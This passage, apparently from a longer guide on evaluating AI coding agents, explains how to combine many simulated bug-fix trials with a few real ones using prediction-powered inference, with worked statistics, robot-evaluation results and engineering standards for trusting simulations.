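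A more serious objection is that people can't read thousands of long logs, so they use language models, which make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. They also recommend comparing the model's labels with human labels on logs that nobody used to develop its instructions.

How accurate the labels must be depends on the question. If the dental company is looking for runs in which the agent deleted customer records, missed cases matter much more than false alarms, which a person can check and discard. If the company wants to know whether agents that write their own tests are more successful, both kinds of mistake could distort the answer. A difference in success might also come from the bugs rather than the tests, since an agent may write tests mainly for easy bugs.

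### Correct many simulated trials with a few real ones

Once the simulation works, the company can measure how much error remains in it. It picks 50 of its 1,050 past bugs at random. The agent tries to fix each of these in the real development system with a live connection, and maintainers decide whether to accept the fix. The agent also attempts all 1,050 bugs in the simulation.

Suppose it passes 80% of the 1,000 simulated trials. On the 50 paired bugs, it passes 78% in the simulation and 60% in reality. The simulation is 18 points too generous on the pairs, so the company subtracts 18 points from the larger result:

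corrected rate = 80% + (60% − 78%) = 62%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. We can also write the calculation as 60% + (80% − 78%). Judging by the simulation, the 50 bugs were slightly harder than the rest, so the method raises the real result by two points.

The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 50 pairs.

| | Accepted in reality | Rejected in reality |
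|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 29 | 10 |
| Failed in simulation | 1 | 10 |

The two results disagree on 11 of the 50 bugs, or 22%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + (0.22 − 0.18²) / 50) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The first term is the uncertainty in the 1,000 simulated trials, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. With only the 50 real trials, the standard error would be √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50), or about 6.9 points. The company would need about 61 real trials to get down to 6.3 without the simulation, so 1,000 simulated trials have saved it roughly 11 real ones.

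More simulated trials would barely reduce the standard error. Even an unlimited number would eliminate only the first term, leaving a standard error of 6.1 points from the second.

### Why frequent disagreement removes the gain

The simulation helps only to the extent that it predicts which bugs the agent will fix in reality. Suppose the averages were the same, but 15 bugs passed only in simulation and 6 only in reality. The results would differ on 42% of the bugs, about as often as if they were unrelated. The corrected estimate would still be 62%, but its standard error would be 8.9 points, so the company would do better to ignore the simulation.

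*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts poorly, which avoids most of this problem. With the original pairs, the best weight is about 0.62. The estimate becomes 60% + 0.62 × 2%, or about 61.2%, and the standard error falls to about 5.8 points. With unrelated results, the weight would be close to zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the weighted method is no worse than using real data alone in large samples. But testers have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses when this cancels the benefit in small samples.

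*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that, with the best weight, the reduction in variance (the square of the standard error) depends on the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. In the company's original example, the correlation is about 0.55 and the variance falls by 29%. If the correlation were half as large, the variance would fall by only about 7%. The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 50 bugs came from five parts of the program, the company would learn less from them than from 50 unrelated bugs, and it would need the version of the calculation for grouped data.

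### Prediction-powered inference on real robots

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm. They had trained a control program to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and wanted to know how well it handled other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a photograph.

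The evaluation used 60 paired objects at a time and up to 700 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.72, and the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone. With a second, more general control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

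They then left out the hardest of the second program's four starting positions. From the other three, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulation couldn't predict the few differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the method gave no benefit. A simulator can therefore be useful for one set of tasks and useless for a subset of them, even with the same robot and software.

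Badithela and colleagues improved the match by running each simulated trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaging the results. The dental company could similarly let the agent attempt each simulated bug several times. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same combination of paired and simulated trials for robots that do delicate manual tasks.

The company can also use the pairs to improve the simulation. If it finds that most of the ten false passes broke another screen in the program, it can add tests for those screens. It would then need new pairs to measure the remaining error, because a simulation adjusted to fit 50 particular bugs will seem more accurate on those 50 than on others.

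### How much evidence a decision needs

Engineers have standards for deciding when to trust a simulation. NASA developed NASA-STD-7009 after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes ASME V&V 40 for computer models of medical devices. Under both standards, the evidence that a simulation can be trusted must be stronger when a decision depends more heavily on it or when a wrong decision would have more serious consequences.

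V&V 40 begins, as the dental company did, with the question and the intended use of the model. Users then decide how much evidence they need from verification, which checks that the program does what its builders intended, and from validation, which compares its results with reality. Under NASA's standard, users also rate factors such as the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the experience of the people involved. Neither standard sets one level of accuracy for every simulation.

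Caban proposes something similar for the people or models that grade agents. He measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. He would accept a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system is deployed. The last two thresholds are his own proposals. Graders can agree perfectly about a badly simulated conversation, so high agreement doesn't replace validating the simulation.

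For the dental company, a wrong decision would waste some reviewing time. The 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from about 50% to 74%, above the 40% the company needs. The 50 real trials alone would have given an interval of 46% to 74% and led to the same decision. The simulation was more valuable earlier, when the company used it to find faulty tasks and test different conditions.

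If the agent could release fixes without review, the company would need much stronger evidence. One bad fix might delete patients' appointments, and 50 trials without such an accident would still be compatible with an accident rate of almost 6%. The company would need about 3,000 trials without an accident to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. It can't run that many in its real system, so it would have to show that the simulation reproduces the ways appointments get deleted.

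### Report the claim with its conditions

The company can now report that this version of the agent, given $20 and one attempt per bug, writes an acceptable fix for about 62% of bugs like those of the past three years, with a 95% interval from 50% to 74%. It should add that the estimate comes from 1,000 simulated trials and 50 pairs, and that the company's own maintainers judged the real fixes.

It should also report the 80% simulated score, so that readers can see how large the correction was, and list any runs it excluded because of a broken set-up or an out-of-scope action. The estimate doesn't apply to a new mobile app with different code. A new version of the agent would need new pairs, because it might pass the automatic tests more often without satisfying the maintainers more often.
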